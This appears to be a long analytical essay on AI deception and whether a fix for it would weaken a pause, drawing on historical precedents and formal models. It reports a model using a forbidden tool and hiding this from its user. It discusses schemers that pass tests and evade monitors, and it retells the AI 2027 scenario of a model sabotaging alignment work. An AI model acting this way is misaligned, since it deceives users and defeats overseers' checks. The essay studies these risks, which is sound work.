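In one session, Opus 5 fetched a web page with a tool its instructions had forbidden and did not tell the user. The translations from that moment suggested the model represented its action as "deceptive" and "dishonest". In an expense-checking task with no mention of grading, the translations referred to a grader and what it might want. These details would be useful to an examiner because the model left them out of what it wrote.

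But Anthropic mostly applied the tool to transcripts that its other monitors had already flagged, and largely to an earlier version of the model. A successful schemer would behave well and not be flagged, so this search would probably miss it. Also applying the tool to a random sample of ordinary sessions would be a better test, but more expensive.

Translation adds uncertainty because another trained system produces the descriptions, and it might leave something out or use a human word for something slightly different from what people mean by it. A report of "dishonest" is a good reason to investigate, but if the tool reports nothing, people need to know how often it misses models that are hiding something.

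### How the evidence becomes a risk rating

Companies have to combine all this into a judgement. In July, Anthropic rated the risk of seriously harmful outcomes from misaligned actions by its models, including Opus 5, as "very low", though higher than for models before Mythos Preview. It raised the rating in August. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, calls the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low rather than very low" and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Three weeks later, its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low", and Mythos 5.2 received the same rating in November.

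Anthropic's audit scores reached their best level yet in the same months that its risk rating got worse. The company deserves credit for giving a few surprising incidents more weight than thousands of successful tests. The worse rating suggests that the tests had missed something about how models behave in unusual conditions, or at least that Anthropic could no longer be as sure that they hadn't.

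A low risk rating does not mean that Anthropic has shown its models to be honest, and an official who took it to mean that deception is solved would be making a serious mistake. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is in effect a safety case for the company's models. It argues that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting secretly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if either judgement were wrong. A model could be a schemer and still pose a low risk because it was too bad at acting secretly to succeed.

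The words also have no numbers attached. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the "low" rating but complains that Anthropic collects a lot of data, then decides its risk ratings by "vibes". He thinks this usually leads to good decisions. But vibes would be a poor way to decide when to end a pause, because nobody could tell beforehand what evidence would be enough, and people under pressure to resume might settle for whatever they had.

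### Why optimists think the evidence could add up

Several imperfect tests can take the place of a perfect one if they fail for different reasons. The Risk Report gives four grounds for thinking severe hidden misalignment very unlikely: Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experience with training designed to go wrong, how it trained the current models, and its alignment test results. Each ground alone makes hidden misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

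Weak grounds can together support a strong conclusion. If the chance of scheming again starts at 20 per cent, the odds are 1 to 4. If each of the four grounds halves the odds, they fall to 1 to 64, or a chance of about 1.5 per cent. A schemer would have to pass all four kinds of scrutiny, and passing one wouldn't help it pass the next.

Optimists can add that developers can watch a model throughout training, including when it is too weak to hide anything well. To keep a secret aim hidden, the model would have to leave no trace of it in its early behaviour, its written reasoning or its internal activity. Help Net Security reports that three outside evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design, also tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release.

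This is a good argument, and I-beam-like certainty is not what most safety decisions require.

Regulators approve new medicines with much less complete knowledge than engineers have of a steel beam, whose maximum load they can calculate fairly exactly. The weak point is the assumption that the four grounds are independent. If one flaw could make all of them look reassuring, they might together provide no more evidence than one alone, and the chance of scheming would then be 11 per cent instead of 1.5 per cent.

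The errors in these checks might overlap. Claude models did much of the assessment of Opus 5, as investigators, judges and readers of its training records, so they might share a blind spot with it or with each other. A model that recognises when it is being tested could also distort several kinds of evidence at once. Researchers can reduce the overlap by using tools from different developers and letting outsiders design some of the tests.

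### Whether success carries over to stronger models

Pessimists can accept the optimists' whole case about current models and still object to applying it to future ones. Part of the case that current models are safe is that they aren't good enough at deception to defeat the assessment. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 makes this an explicit step in its argument, and one reason it gives is the model's limited reliability on complex tasks. That reason gets weaker as companies make their models more reliable, which they have a commercial incentive to do.

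Some of the measurements already support this. Newer models are better at telling real work from a copy of it, and Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor had. The August Risk Report also lists, as one limit of its own argument, that relevant abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale. If they did, a steady record on weaker models would not reveal the change in advance.

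Optimists can reply that the tools also improve, since a stronger model can be a better investigator. The methods that Chen and colleagues' automated researchers found did work on larger models. But those models were still small, at 4.7 times the size of a very small one, and had no evident reason to resist the change. The comparison shows that some fixes still work after a modest increase in size, but not what happens when a model becomes able to understand the fix and work against it.

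Mistakes can also do more harm as models become more capable. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz notes Anthropic's point that the most aligned model so far can also be the one whose failures are most dangerous, because people give a more capable model more important work and supervise it less. If a new model is half as likely to scheme but could do ten times as much damage, the expected harm is five times as high.

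### What a convincing demonstration would contain

To convince a sceptic, a laboratory should first write down exactly what it claims. People can check the claim "our method detects hidden aims in models up to this level of capability, in these uses", but not the claim "deception is solved". The laboratory should also say in advance which results would prove it wrong. Otherwise it can explain away each failure as a peculiarity of one test.

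The laboratory would then need to test its method in a blind trial. Other teams, ideally at rival companies, would train some models to hide an aim and leave others honest, using methods the laboratory didn't know about, and the laboratory would have to say which were which. In the Bayesian example, passing a single test could lower the estimated chance that a model is scheming from 20 per cent to 1 per cent only if no more than about 4 per cent of schemers passed. To be reasonably sure of that, the laboratory would have to catch about 75 planted schemers in a row. Those 75 would also have to be quite different from one another, because catching the same trick 75 times would be little evidence that the method could catch others.

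At least two methods should work separately on the same models. Suppose a behavioural test and an inspection of internal activity each miss 20 per cent of schemers. If their misses are independent, only 4 per cent of schemers get past both. If they miss the same ones, 20 per cent still get past both. The trial can measure this overlap directly, so there is no need to assume the misses are independent.

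The laboratory should also show that its models behave the same way whether or not they suspect a test, and repeat the whole trial after training the models further. Outsiders should have enough access to run the trial themselves and the freedom to publish bad results.

Even this would show only that the method works on models like those in the trial. To test it on stronger models, the laboratory could keep the method unchanged, predict how well it would work on the next generation and then check. Several correct predictions would be impressive, but confidence would grow slowly. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for someone who starts with no idea how often a method works, puts the chance of another success after *n* successes in a row at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After three successes that is 80 per cent. Reaching 99 per cent would take 98 successful generations, and the rule applies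 only if each generation is like the last, which pessimists deny.

To do better than this, researchers would need to understand why the method works. Suppose they could show that any model carrying out a long plan has to represent its goal internally in a form their tool can read. They could then work out which kinds of model the tool should fail on, build weak examples and test whether it failed where they expected. If the predictions held, they would have a reason to trust the tool on a stronger model of a kind their theory covers, and they would know which new designs should make them stop trusting it.

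## How decision makers respond when a fix looks sufficient

Officials probably won't wait for a theory like that. They will have a laboratory's results, experts who disagree about them, and companies that want to resume training. If the results look good enough, officials may stop treating deception as a reason for delay long before anyone knows whether the method works on stronger models.

### What a fix does to the politics of delay

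A pause needs votes from people who want it for different reasons. Suppose 55 of 100 legislators support one, some because they fear deception by AI and others because they fear unemployment or concentrated power. A laboratory then announces a test for deception that all 100 trust. The table shows how they might vote on the pause, and on a milder law that would let development continue if every new model passed the test.

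| Legislators | Number | Pause, before the test | Pause, after the test | Law requiring the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried only about deception | 15 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Worried about deception and other things | 15 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Worried only about other things | 25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Against a pause, but willing to accept a rule that companies can meet | 20 | No | No | Yes |
| Against any limit | 25 | No | No | No |
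| Votes in favour | | 55 | 40 | 75 |

The pause loses its majority even though 40 legislators still want it. But the test also wins over 20 legislators who would never have voted for an open-ended halt, because it gives companies a standard they can meet. A fix can therefore both end a pause and make regulation easier to pass. Whether that is good depends on whether the test works and whether the pause would have survived without it.

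The 40 who still want a pause also have a harder case to make. Before the test, developers had to explain why it was safe to continue, but afterwards people who want delay have to explain what they are waiting for. The ethicist Daniel Callahan raised this problem in the 1970s, when the US government was deciding how to regulate genetic engineering. According to a *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, he asked whether scientists had to show that their experiments were harmless or the public had to make the case against them. He favoured caution because nobody was morally obliged to do the research, but everyone was obliged to do no harm. The biologist Robert Sinsheimer added that people could stop making the pesticide DDT but could not recall an organism that had escaped.

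Companies that would profit from resuming development have a reason to promote the fix. They can do this without lying, by reporting a true result for today's models and leaving politicians to assume it applies to later ones. A company would also promote a method that worked, so officials can learn very little from its enthusiasm about whether a method works.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, argues in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that solving a visible problem can expose people to a less visible one. He calls a problem legible if leaders understand it well enough that they probably wouldn't deploy an AI until it was solved. Working on such a problem brings deployment closer, which leaves less time for the problems leaders don't understand. He concludes that it can be better to make an obscure problem legible than to solve a legible one.

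For example, suppose leaders will deploy a powerful AI as soon as researchers solve deception, which will take five years. Researchers will need eight years to solve a second problem, which leaders don't understand. People will then live with the second problem for three years. If more researchers work on deception and solve it in three years, but the second problem still takes eight, people will live with it for five years.

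This assumes that work on deception doesn't help with anything else. Dai anticipates the reply, which he attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that people sometimes have to solve a legible problem before an obscure one. If faster progress on deception also let researchers deal with the second danger in five years instead of eight, people would live with that danger for only two years. A commenter on the post distrusts any argument that people shouldn't do something good because others might react badly, and suggests working on the bad reaction instead. Someone objects in reply that people who make AI more capable defend their work in much the same way. Elsewhere in the comments, one participant suggests that the most important obscure problem may be that leaders don't realise they shouldn't base decisions on the legible problems alone.

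### Genetic engineering, 1974 to 1980

The moratorium on recombinant DNA began because some biologists feared their experiments might accidentally produce bacteria that resisted antibiotics, made toxins or carried genes from tumour viruses. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, asked scientists around the world to put off the most worrying experiments.

Under the recombinant DNA moratorium, scientists would wait until somebody had evaluated the hazards better or had developed adequate ways to prevent the molecules from spreading (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Because either condition was enough, they could resume without knowing how dangerous the molecules were, as long as they could contain them.

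About 150 molecular biologists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide what to do next. On the second day, James Watson, who had helped to launch the moratorium, called for an end to it. Maxine Singer, one of the conference's organisers, asked him what had changed in the last six months. Scientists had not learned much more about the hazards in that time. But that afternoon the biologist Sydney Brenner led a session on biological containment, which meant using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Several participants worked late into the night and by morning had designed a safer virus on paper.

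Two days after Brenner's session, an overwhelming majority voted that work should proceed with appropriate safeguards and that "the pause is over". They were relying partly on organisms that would die if they escaped, which nobody had built yet. *Auxotrophy to Xeno-DNA* dates the first such strain of the bacterium *E. coli* to 1977. Roy Curtiss and his colleagues made it dependent on two substances that it couldn't produce.

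The scientists replaced the pause with strict rules, so this is not a clear case of people abandoning a pause because of a promised fix. The day after the conference, a new committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, adopted the conference's statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The NIH published full guidelines, with four levels of laboratory security, in June 1976. Canada and several western European countries agreed to follow them, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

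A standard that laboratories could meet also helped settle a local dispute. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, suspended some of the riskier work while eight citizens studied it. The council then let the work resume under rules only slightly stricter than the NIH's, as Time's *Doomsday* reported.

The scientists were less successful at addressing other worries. An activist group, Science for the People, wrote to the conference asking it to continue the moratorium until the public had more say, but the participants never formally discussed the letter. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the early concerns had largely narrowed to the danger from cancer viruses. Using weak bacteria was a reasonable response to that danger, but it didn't settle who should decide how people alter living things.

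Opposition grew after the pause ended. Friends of the Earth sued, several towns held angry hearings, and members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, none of which became law. The National Library of Medicine blames divisions within Congress, while Susan Wright's history *Molecular Politics* has a chapter called "Derailing Legislation" that treats biomedical research as an "affected industry". These explanations are compatible, since lobbying works best on a divided legislature.

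The NIH did not relax the rules much until the end of 1978. By then, specialists at a 1977 meeting in Falmouth had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ, and experiments with *E. coli* had produced no harmful side effects. The revised guidelines of January 1979 therefore eased the rules for *E. coli*. A year later, another revision lowered the requirements for some experiments with the standard strain, which about 80 per cent of all studies used, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). No one accidentally created an epidemic germ in the first three decades of the research.

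On the whole, this is an encouraging precedent. The scientists resumed work early, relying on a partly hypothetical fix, but they did so under restrictions and waited almost four years for evidence before loosening them. The NIH also preferred guidelines to laws because guidelines are easier to revise, which would have helped if the evidence had been bad.

This story calls for caution, partly because Fredrickson is judging a policy he helped make. As NIH director, he published the 1976 guidelines before the environmental impact statement was finished because he thought it most urgent to let research proceed. The NIH was also regulating research that it paid for, which the biochemist Erwin Chargaff called a conflict of interest. To his credit, Fredrickson insists that nobody should defend the Asilomar decision by pointing out that the feared disasters never happened. The scientists didn't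 know in 1975 that the disasters wouldn't happen, and they might have made a bad decision and been lucky.

The comparison with deception fails because a scheming model could recognise a test and behave well to reassure researchers, which a bacterium can't do. Researchers can therefore measure how well a weakened bacterium is contained by growing a known number of cells without the nutrient they need and counting the survivors, including any that have mutated.

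The incentives were different too. Most of the scientists in 1975 worked in universities and depended on public money, so the NIH could enforce its rules by withdrawing grants. Homeland Security News Wire observes that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may be able to. AI companies would face far more pressure to loosen the rules before the evidence came in.

### Clean bombs and underground tests

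In the 1950s many people opposed nuclear tests because of fallout, the radioactive material that explosions in the atmosphere scatter over great distances. In June 1957 the physicists Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Mark Mills told President Eisenhower that they could develop "clean" hydrogen bombs, with very little fallout, if testing continued for several more years. All three had ties to the Livermore laboratory, which designed such weapons and would have had much less to do under a test ban.

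Their fix required more of the testing that critics wanted to stop. This made it particularly useful as an argument against a ban, because anyone who stopped the tests could be accused of keeping bombs dirty. People who say that only further AI development can make AI safe are making the same kind of argument. They may be right, but their promise can justify continuing for as long as the fix remains unfinished.

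Even a successful clean bomb would have answered only the objection to fallout, and only partly, because hydrogen bombs need a fission explosion to set them off and that always produces some fallout. Many supporters of a test ban also wanted to slow the arms race, which a cleaner bomb would not have done.

The promise of a clean bomb seems to have made Eisenhower more reluctant to stop nuclear testing, but not for long. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, he gave more influence to scientists who disagreed with Teller. In August 1958 he offered to suspend testing, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped that autumn. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. If the promise delayed the suspension at all, the delay was probably about a year. Its effect is hard to separate from that of Eisenhower's other doubts about a ban, especially about whether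 inspectors could detect Soviet cheating.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 was a much better fix for fallout. The same three countries agreed not to test in the atmosphere, in space or under water, but continued testing underground. To win support for the treaty, President Kennedy promised the military and the Senate a vigorous programme of underground tests. The United States carried out hundreds more tests before it stopped in 1992. A treaty banning all nuclear explosions did not open for signature until 1996.

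The partial treaty probably weakened the movement for a full ban during this 33-year wait, because people who had worried mainly about fallout no longer had much reason to campaign. However, negotiators had already failed to agree on a full ban in 1963, largely because the United States wanted more inspections on Soviet territory than the Soviet Union would accept. If they had rejected the partial treaty, they might have got no treaty at all, and atmospheric tests might have continued.

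Supporters of an AI pause could face the same choice if governments offered them a law requiring tests for deception. But the negotiators of 1963 could be sure that moving nuclear tests underground would greatly reduce fallout, and scientists could confirm this by measuring radioactivity in air, milk and children's teeth. If a test for deception didn't work, people would have no similarly easy way to find out that accepting the law had been a mistake.

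### Whether hearing about a fix makes people complacent

Unlike historians studying clean bombs in the Cold War, psychologists and economists can run experiments in which they tell some people about a possible fix, leave others uninformed and compare what they do. They have done this with solar geoengineering, a proposed response to climate change that would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, because critics fear that it will weaken support for cutting emissions.

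Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016), in *Knowledge about Aerosol Injection Does Not Reduce Individual Mitigation Efforts*, gave more than 650 people in Germany a chance to spend money on offsetting carbon emissions. The researchers told some participants that spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could partly address climate change. Those participants spent more on offsets than the others. They appeared to find the technology threatening, so hearing about it may have made climate change seem more serious.

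*The Influence of Learning about Carbon Dioxide Removal on Support for Mitigation Policies* (Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues, 2017) found some evidence of complacency among people who read about a different technology, removing carbon dioxide from the air. In a survey of 984 American adults, reading about several forms of it made climate change seem less threatening, which lowered support for cutting emissions. This indirect effect was stronger among conservatives. In some cases the information also increased support in other ways, which partly offset the effect.

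One plausible explanation for the difference is that a frightening fix reminds people how bad the problem is, while a pleasant one makes it seem smaller. A deception test would probably seem pleasant, because it has no obvious side effects and would come with good news about the models. If so, complacency is a greater danger with a deception test than with putting particles in the atmosphere, although no one has tested that directly.

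Leaders may also overestimate how complacent other people will be. In *Anticipating Moral Hazard Undermines Climate Mitigation in an Experimental Geoengineering Game*, Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022) had one player, the policymaker, choose whether to use geoengineering, while the other players chose how much to contribute to preventing a simulated disaster. The other players kept contributing when the policymaker used geoengineering. But policymakers expected them to stop and so avoided using it, which left everyone worse off. Safety researchers could make the same mistake if they kept quiet about a good method because they feared that politicians would overreact.

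These experiments are weak evidence of how governments would respond. The participants were mostly ordinary people making small decisions soon after hearing about a technology, and they had no lobbyists, shareholders or foreign rivals to think about. A minister under pressure to resume AI development might readily accept a fix that a voter would distrust.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The first version, published in September 2023, defined a series of AI Safety Levels. When a model became capable enough to reach the next level, Anthropic was supposed to have stricter safeguards ready. If its models improved faster than its safeguards, the policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause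 dangerous AI development*.

Anthropic met the third level of its policy in May 2025 by introducing safeguards, mainly filters to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. It found the cost reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the original policy, and California, New York and the European Union later began requiring companies to publish such frameworks. This is decent evidence that an attainable standard can spread, although publishing a framework is much easier than keeping to a strict one.

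Anthropic had left the fourth level and beyond largely undefined, intending to define them later. On 24 February 2026 it instead published version 3.0, which drops the pledge to pause. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call this the most significant update to the policy so far.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for rewriting the policy. The first was that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

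Anthropic's second reason was that it had hoped governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but politicians had become more interested in competitiveness and growth. Its third reason was that a single company might be unable to meet the requirements of the higher levels. For example, a RAND report described security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

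Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels so they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes safety goals that it calls nonbinding, and every three to six months it publishes a report on its models' risks. Outside experts must review the report in some circumstances.

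Anthropic's change to its commitment was more honest than lowering a standard and pretending to meet it. It was also convenient, because it came before the commitment could force the company to stop. Anthropic says openly that it restructured the policy "before we reach these higher levels".

People disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise. An employee's personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions mentioned dropping key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The post accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on another copy of the post replies that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that some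 outsiders now consider any laboratory's safety commitments worthless.

That goes too far, since Anthropic kept to its third level, and in November it delayed pretraining a model though no pledge required it to. It is more reasonable to conclude that a company may keep a demanding promise until doing so would mean falling behind, and then rewrite it.

This case differs from the others because Anthropic did not claim to have fixed anything. A promise to wait for a solution can weaken just because the solution is too far away. The company kept the standard it could meet and dropped the pledge it feared it couldn't keep, which gives some support to the idea that a credible fix can help regulation. A good test for deception might therefore make it easier to keep a promise to stop dangerous models. But a company that had promised to wait for such a test would be tempted to accept a mediocre one,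 particularly if the alternative was to abandon the promise in public.

A treaty would be harder to rewrite than a company's policy. Anthropic didn't need anyone else's permission to revise its own rules, but under the Scher draft the United States and China would both have to agree to loosen the limits. Both governments might still want to do so at the same time, if each either believed the problem was solved or had grown tired of waiting.

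### The vote in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional scenario in which a quick fix prevents a pause. An American company, OpenBrain, has built Agent-4, a model that is better than any human at AI research. Agent-4 is also a schemer, and it is helping to design its own successor.

The company's safety researchers find several warning signs. When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if the undamaged model had been quietly sabotaging the work. Tools that read its internal activity also suggest it is thinking about deception and takeover surprisingly often. But those tools sometimes raise false alarms, so nobody can prove anything. The researchers ask the company to stop using the model until they know more.

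Someone leaks their memo to a newspaper, and the government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. The less worried researchers and executives tell the committee that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese rival is only two months behind. OpenBrain's chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests a compromise of giving Agent-4 more safety training and better monitoring while development continues at almost full speed. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

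OpenBrain then changes the document that describes how the model should behave, and retrains the model a little with a new technique. The warning signs disappear, but the underlying problem remains, and Agent-4 carries on more carefully than before.

Most of the committee needed only a plan that sounded responsible and required less sacrifice than stopping, whether or not they believed Agent-4 was honest. An executive with a stake in the decision supplied one. This seems realistic, because officials who would never vote to ignore a danger might easily vote for a less demanding way to deal with it.

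But we can't learn from the story how likely any of this is, because its writers decided that the model was scheming and that the fixes would fail. They also wrote a second ending, in which OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down (AI Futures Project, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, 2026). Kokotajlo and his colleagues first wrote the ending in which the fixes fail, because it seemed most plausible to them, and then wrote the other to show a more hopeful outcome. They don't recommend either ending as a plan, though they say slowing down was the better choice.

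The real OpenAI has been more cautious than OpenBrain at least once, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. But its decision was easier, because its testers had seen the model misbehave and it could keep developing the same base model. OpenBrain's committee had ambiguous evidence, and stopping would have set the company back far more because it had a close rival and its model did most of its research.

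The committee might have voted differently if it had agreed in advance on what would count as a successful repair. OpenBrain knew which signs had caused the alarm, so removing those signs was poor evidence that it had changed the model's aims. Its researchers could have held back one test while choosing the fixes, and stopped using Agent-4 until they had the result.

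## Whether progress on alignment makes delay more or less worthwhile

The repair in *AI 2027* failed, but a real breakthrough in alignment would also leave officials with a hard decision about whether to pause. A pause would remove less danger because AI would already be less dangerous. But if the breakthrough also helped researchers work faster, they could achieve more in each month of a pause. Either effect could be larger.

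### What another year of research is worth

Gan, whose agreement game showed how a pause might break down, uses a formula that lets us compare the two effects. The hazard is the chance of a catastrophe in a given month if none has happened yet. The cumulative hazard, *H*, is the sum of the hazard over the whole period of development, and the chance of a catastrophe during that period is 1 − e^(−*H*). In Gan's scenario, the period runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, *H* is about 1.39, which means a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe.

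Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, which multiplies the hazard by e^(−*S*). A year of research at the usual level of effort raises *S* by 1.03, which cuts the hazard to about 36 per cent of its previous level. This lowers *H* to about 0.49 and the chance of catastrophe to 39 per cent. The table compares this with the effect of the same year of research after three kinds of breakthrough.

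| What has happened | Chance of catastrophe now | After a year of research | Gain from the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No breakthrough | 75% | 39% | 36 points |
| A breakthrough halves the hazard | 50% | 22% | 28 points |
| It halves the hazard and doubles the speed of research | 50% | 8% | 42 points |
| It halves the hazard, but research then goes at half speed | 50% | 34% | 16 points |

If a breakthrough halves the hazard, the next year of delay will be worth less than before unless the breakthrough also makes research about one and a half times as fast. Research could easily slow down instead, as in the last row, because researchers tend to solve the easier problems first.

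People who start out almost certain of disaster should draw a different conclusion. If the chance of catastrophe is 99 per cent, a year of research lowers it to 81 per cent, a drop of 18 points. Once a breakthrough has halved the hazard, the chance is 90 per cent, and the same year of research lowers it to 56 per cent, a drop of 34 points. When the danger is that great, one improvement will probably not prevent the catastrophe, but it makes the next improvement much more likely to do so. Somebody as pessimistic as MIRI could therefore welcome a breakthrough and want a pause more after it than before.

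These calculations use assumed numbers. Gan took the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He then chose the speed of research so that a year's pause would lower the risk to 40 per cent, the project's guess at what a system of outside risk assessment could achieve. The formula is therefore not evidence that a year of research would reduce the risk that much.

The table also leaves out the danger from existing models during a pause. In Gan's scenario, that danger adds only about one percentage point if the pause comes at the very beginning, but it grows quickly as models become more capable. His figures imply that a year's pause halfway up his capability scale would leave the total risk at 67 per cent instead of 40. Some of the difference is risk from before the pause, and the rest comes mostly from spending a year with a more dangerous model. Even if safety research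 went three times as fast during the later pause, the total would be about 45 per cent.

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how this uncertainty affects a regulator who caps the monthly risk of catastrophe. Without any safety knowledge, the last model in the scenario would pose about 57 times the permitted risk, so researchers would have to halve the risk nearly six times. If they used every available chip for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months and all of them about 17. If research were twice as productive as Gan assumes, they would need less than nine months, and if it were a quarter as productive, almost six years.

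Faster research therefore makes each month of delay more valuable but reduces the number of months needed. It also reduces how much customers lose from the delay. At the productivity Gan assumes, a laboratory could keep within the cap by working only on safety for 7.5 months and then following its original development path. Its customers would lose about 4 per cent of the value of five years of service. If research were only just productive enough for this plan to work, they would lose 13 per cent.

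The laboratory can follow its original path after the delay because compute keeps growing while it waits. In the scenario, compute quadruples every year, so a laboratory that starts a year late can develop AI at the original pace with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use many of the rest for safety.

In the main scenario, Gan assumes that knowledge gained from one model protects people from every later model. If a method stops working on stronger models, some of the apparent progress in the table disappears when people most need it.

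### When safer technology makes people take more risk

The formula also assumes that developers behave the same way after a breakthrough as before it, but they may respond by taking more risks. Economists call this risk compensation. Sam Peltzman, for example, argued that drivers in the 1970s responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, which cancelled much of the benefit.

*Notes on risk compensation* explains how this could happen in a single AI laboratory that has no rivals and fully understands the danger. The laboratory chooses how capable an AI to deploy. A more capable AI is worth more if nothing goes wrong, but is more likely to cause a catastrophe, an outcome the laboratory values at zero.

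Suppose life without the new AI is worth 1 unit, an AI of capability *C* adds *C* units, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−*C*/*S*), where *S* now measures the amount of safety work. The laboratory gets the best average result by choosing a capability of *S* − 1, or the highest useful capability if that is lower. In the table, capability above 3 brings no further benefit.

| Safety work | Capability the laboratory chooses | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
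|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 3 | 69% |
| 16 | 3 | 83% |

At first, more safety work makes a catastrophe more likely, because it makes a previously unattractive gamble worth taking. The danger falls only once the laboratory has nothing to gain from going further. According to the post, flying followed a similar path. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Once people were flying, further safety work saved many lives, because pilots had little to gain from flying recklessly. Racing drivers seem much more likely to respond to safety improvements by taking more risk, since going slightly faster can win the race.

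AI developers are probably more like racing drivers than airline pilots, because they have competitors and still have a great deal to gain from more capable models. But the post doesn't estimate how large the effect is in AI, and the numbers in the table only illustrate the mechanism.

A legal limit on capability can prevent this compensation. If a government held capability at 1 while safety work rose from 2 to 4, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would rise from 61 to 78 per cent instead of falling to 47. This is a good argument for keeping a limit in place for a while after a breakthrough, because otherwise developers might use the extra safety to move faster.

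Robert Trager and four colleagues modeled competition between AI developers. In their safety-performance tradeoff model, a company can build a more capable system by accepting more risk. A safety breakthrough makes every level of performance safer, but it also lets each company push performance further to beat its rivals. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that this can cancel the whole benefit. But a breakthrough always helps if companies were already building the most capable systems they could afford. Small breakthroughs are therefore most useful among reckless companies and may achieve nothing among moderately careful ones, which had been limiting performance for safety and can now increase it.

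In this model, total risk can end up higher than before, but only if the safety method works at every level of performance and which company wins depends on performance in a particular way. Modeling Cooperation considers that highly unlikely in practice. A method that doesn't work on more capable systems reduces risk, because no company can rely on it to go further. A test for deception that works only on today's models might therefore do some good, as long as companies know its limits. If they wrongly expect it to keep working on later models, they may speed up anyway.

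Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, use a related model to study how the price of compute affects safety. Each company buys compute and divides it between safety and performance. Its chance of winning is its share of the total performance, and a disaster caused by any company hurts all of them. The model has three important numbers:

- α is how quickly safety improves as a company spends more compute on it.
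- β is how quickly performance improves with compute.
- θ is how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as performance rises.

For identical companies, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a company with an 80 per cent chance of not causing a disaster doubles its spending on compute for both safety and performance. If θ is 2, that chance falls to about 74 per cent, because the added risk from higher performance outweighs the benefit of more safety spending, whereas if θ is 0.5 it rises to about 83 per cent.

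Jensen and colleagues' result suggests that the case for limiting compute would weaken most if someone found a safety method that kept working well as models improved, though they did not study safety breakthroughs. Such a method would lower θ. If θ fell below α/β, making compute more expensive would increase the danger, because companies would cut back on safety as well as performance. As long as θ stayed above α/β, making compute more expensive would still help. Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI, and the result comes from solving many cases on a computer rather than from a proof.

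Milder versions of the model give more reassuring results. *Safety and performance with competing managers* leaves out θ and examines what happens when safety becomes cheaper to produce. Companies in its model spend more on performance but also end up safer. So it seems reasonable to expect competitors to use up some, perhaps most, of a breakthrough's benefit, but not to expect breakthroughs to usually make things worse.

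A breakthrough can also make rivals more willing to race, as in the earlier example of two countries deciding whether to pause. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar result from a model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms can keep racing forever if the danger is low, but not if it is high.

### How long people should wait

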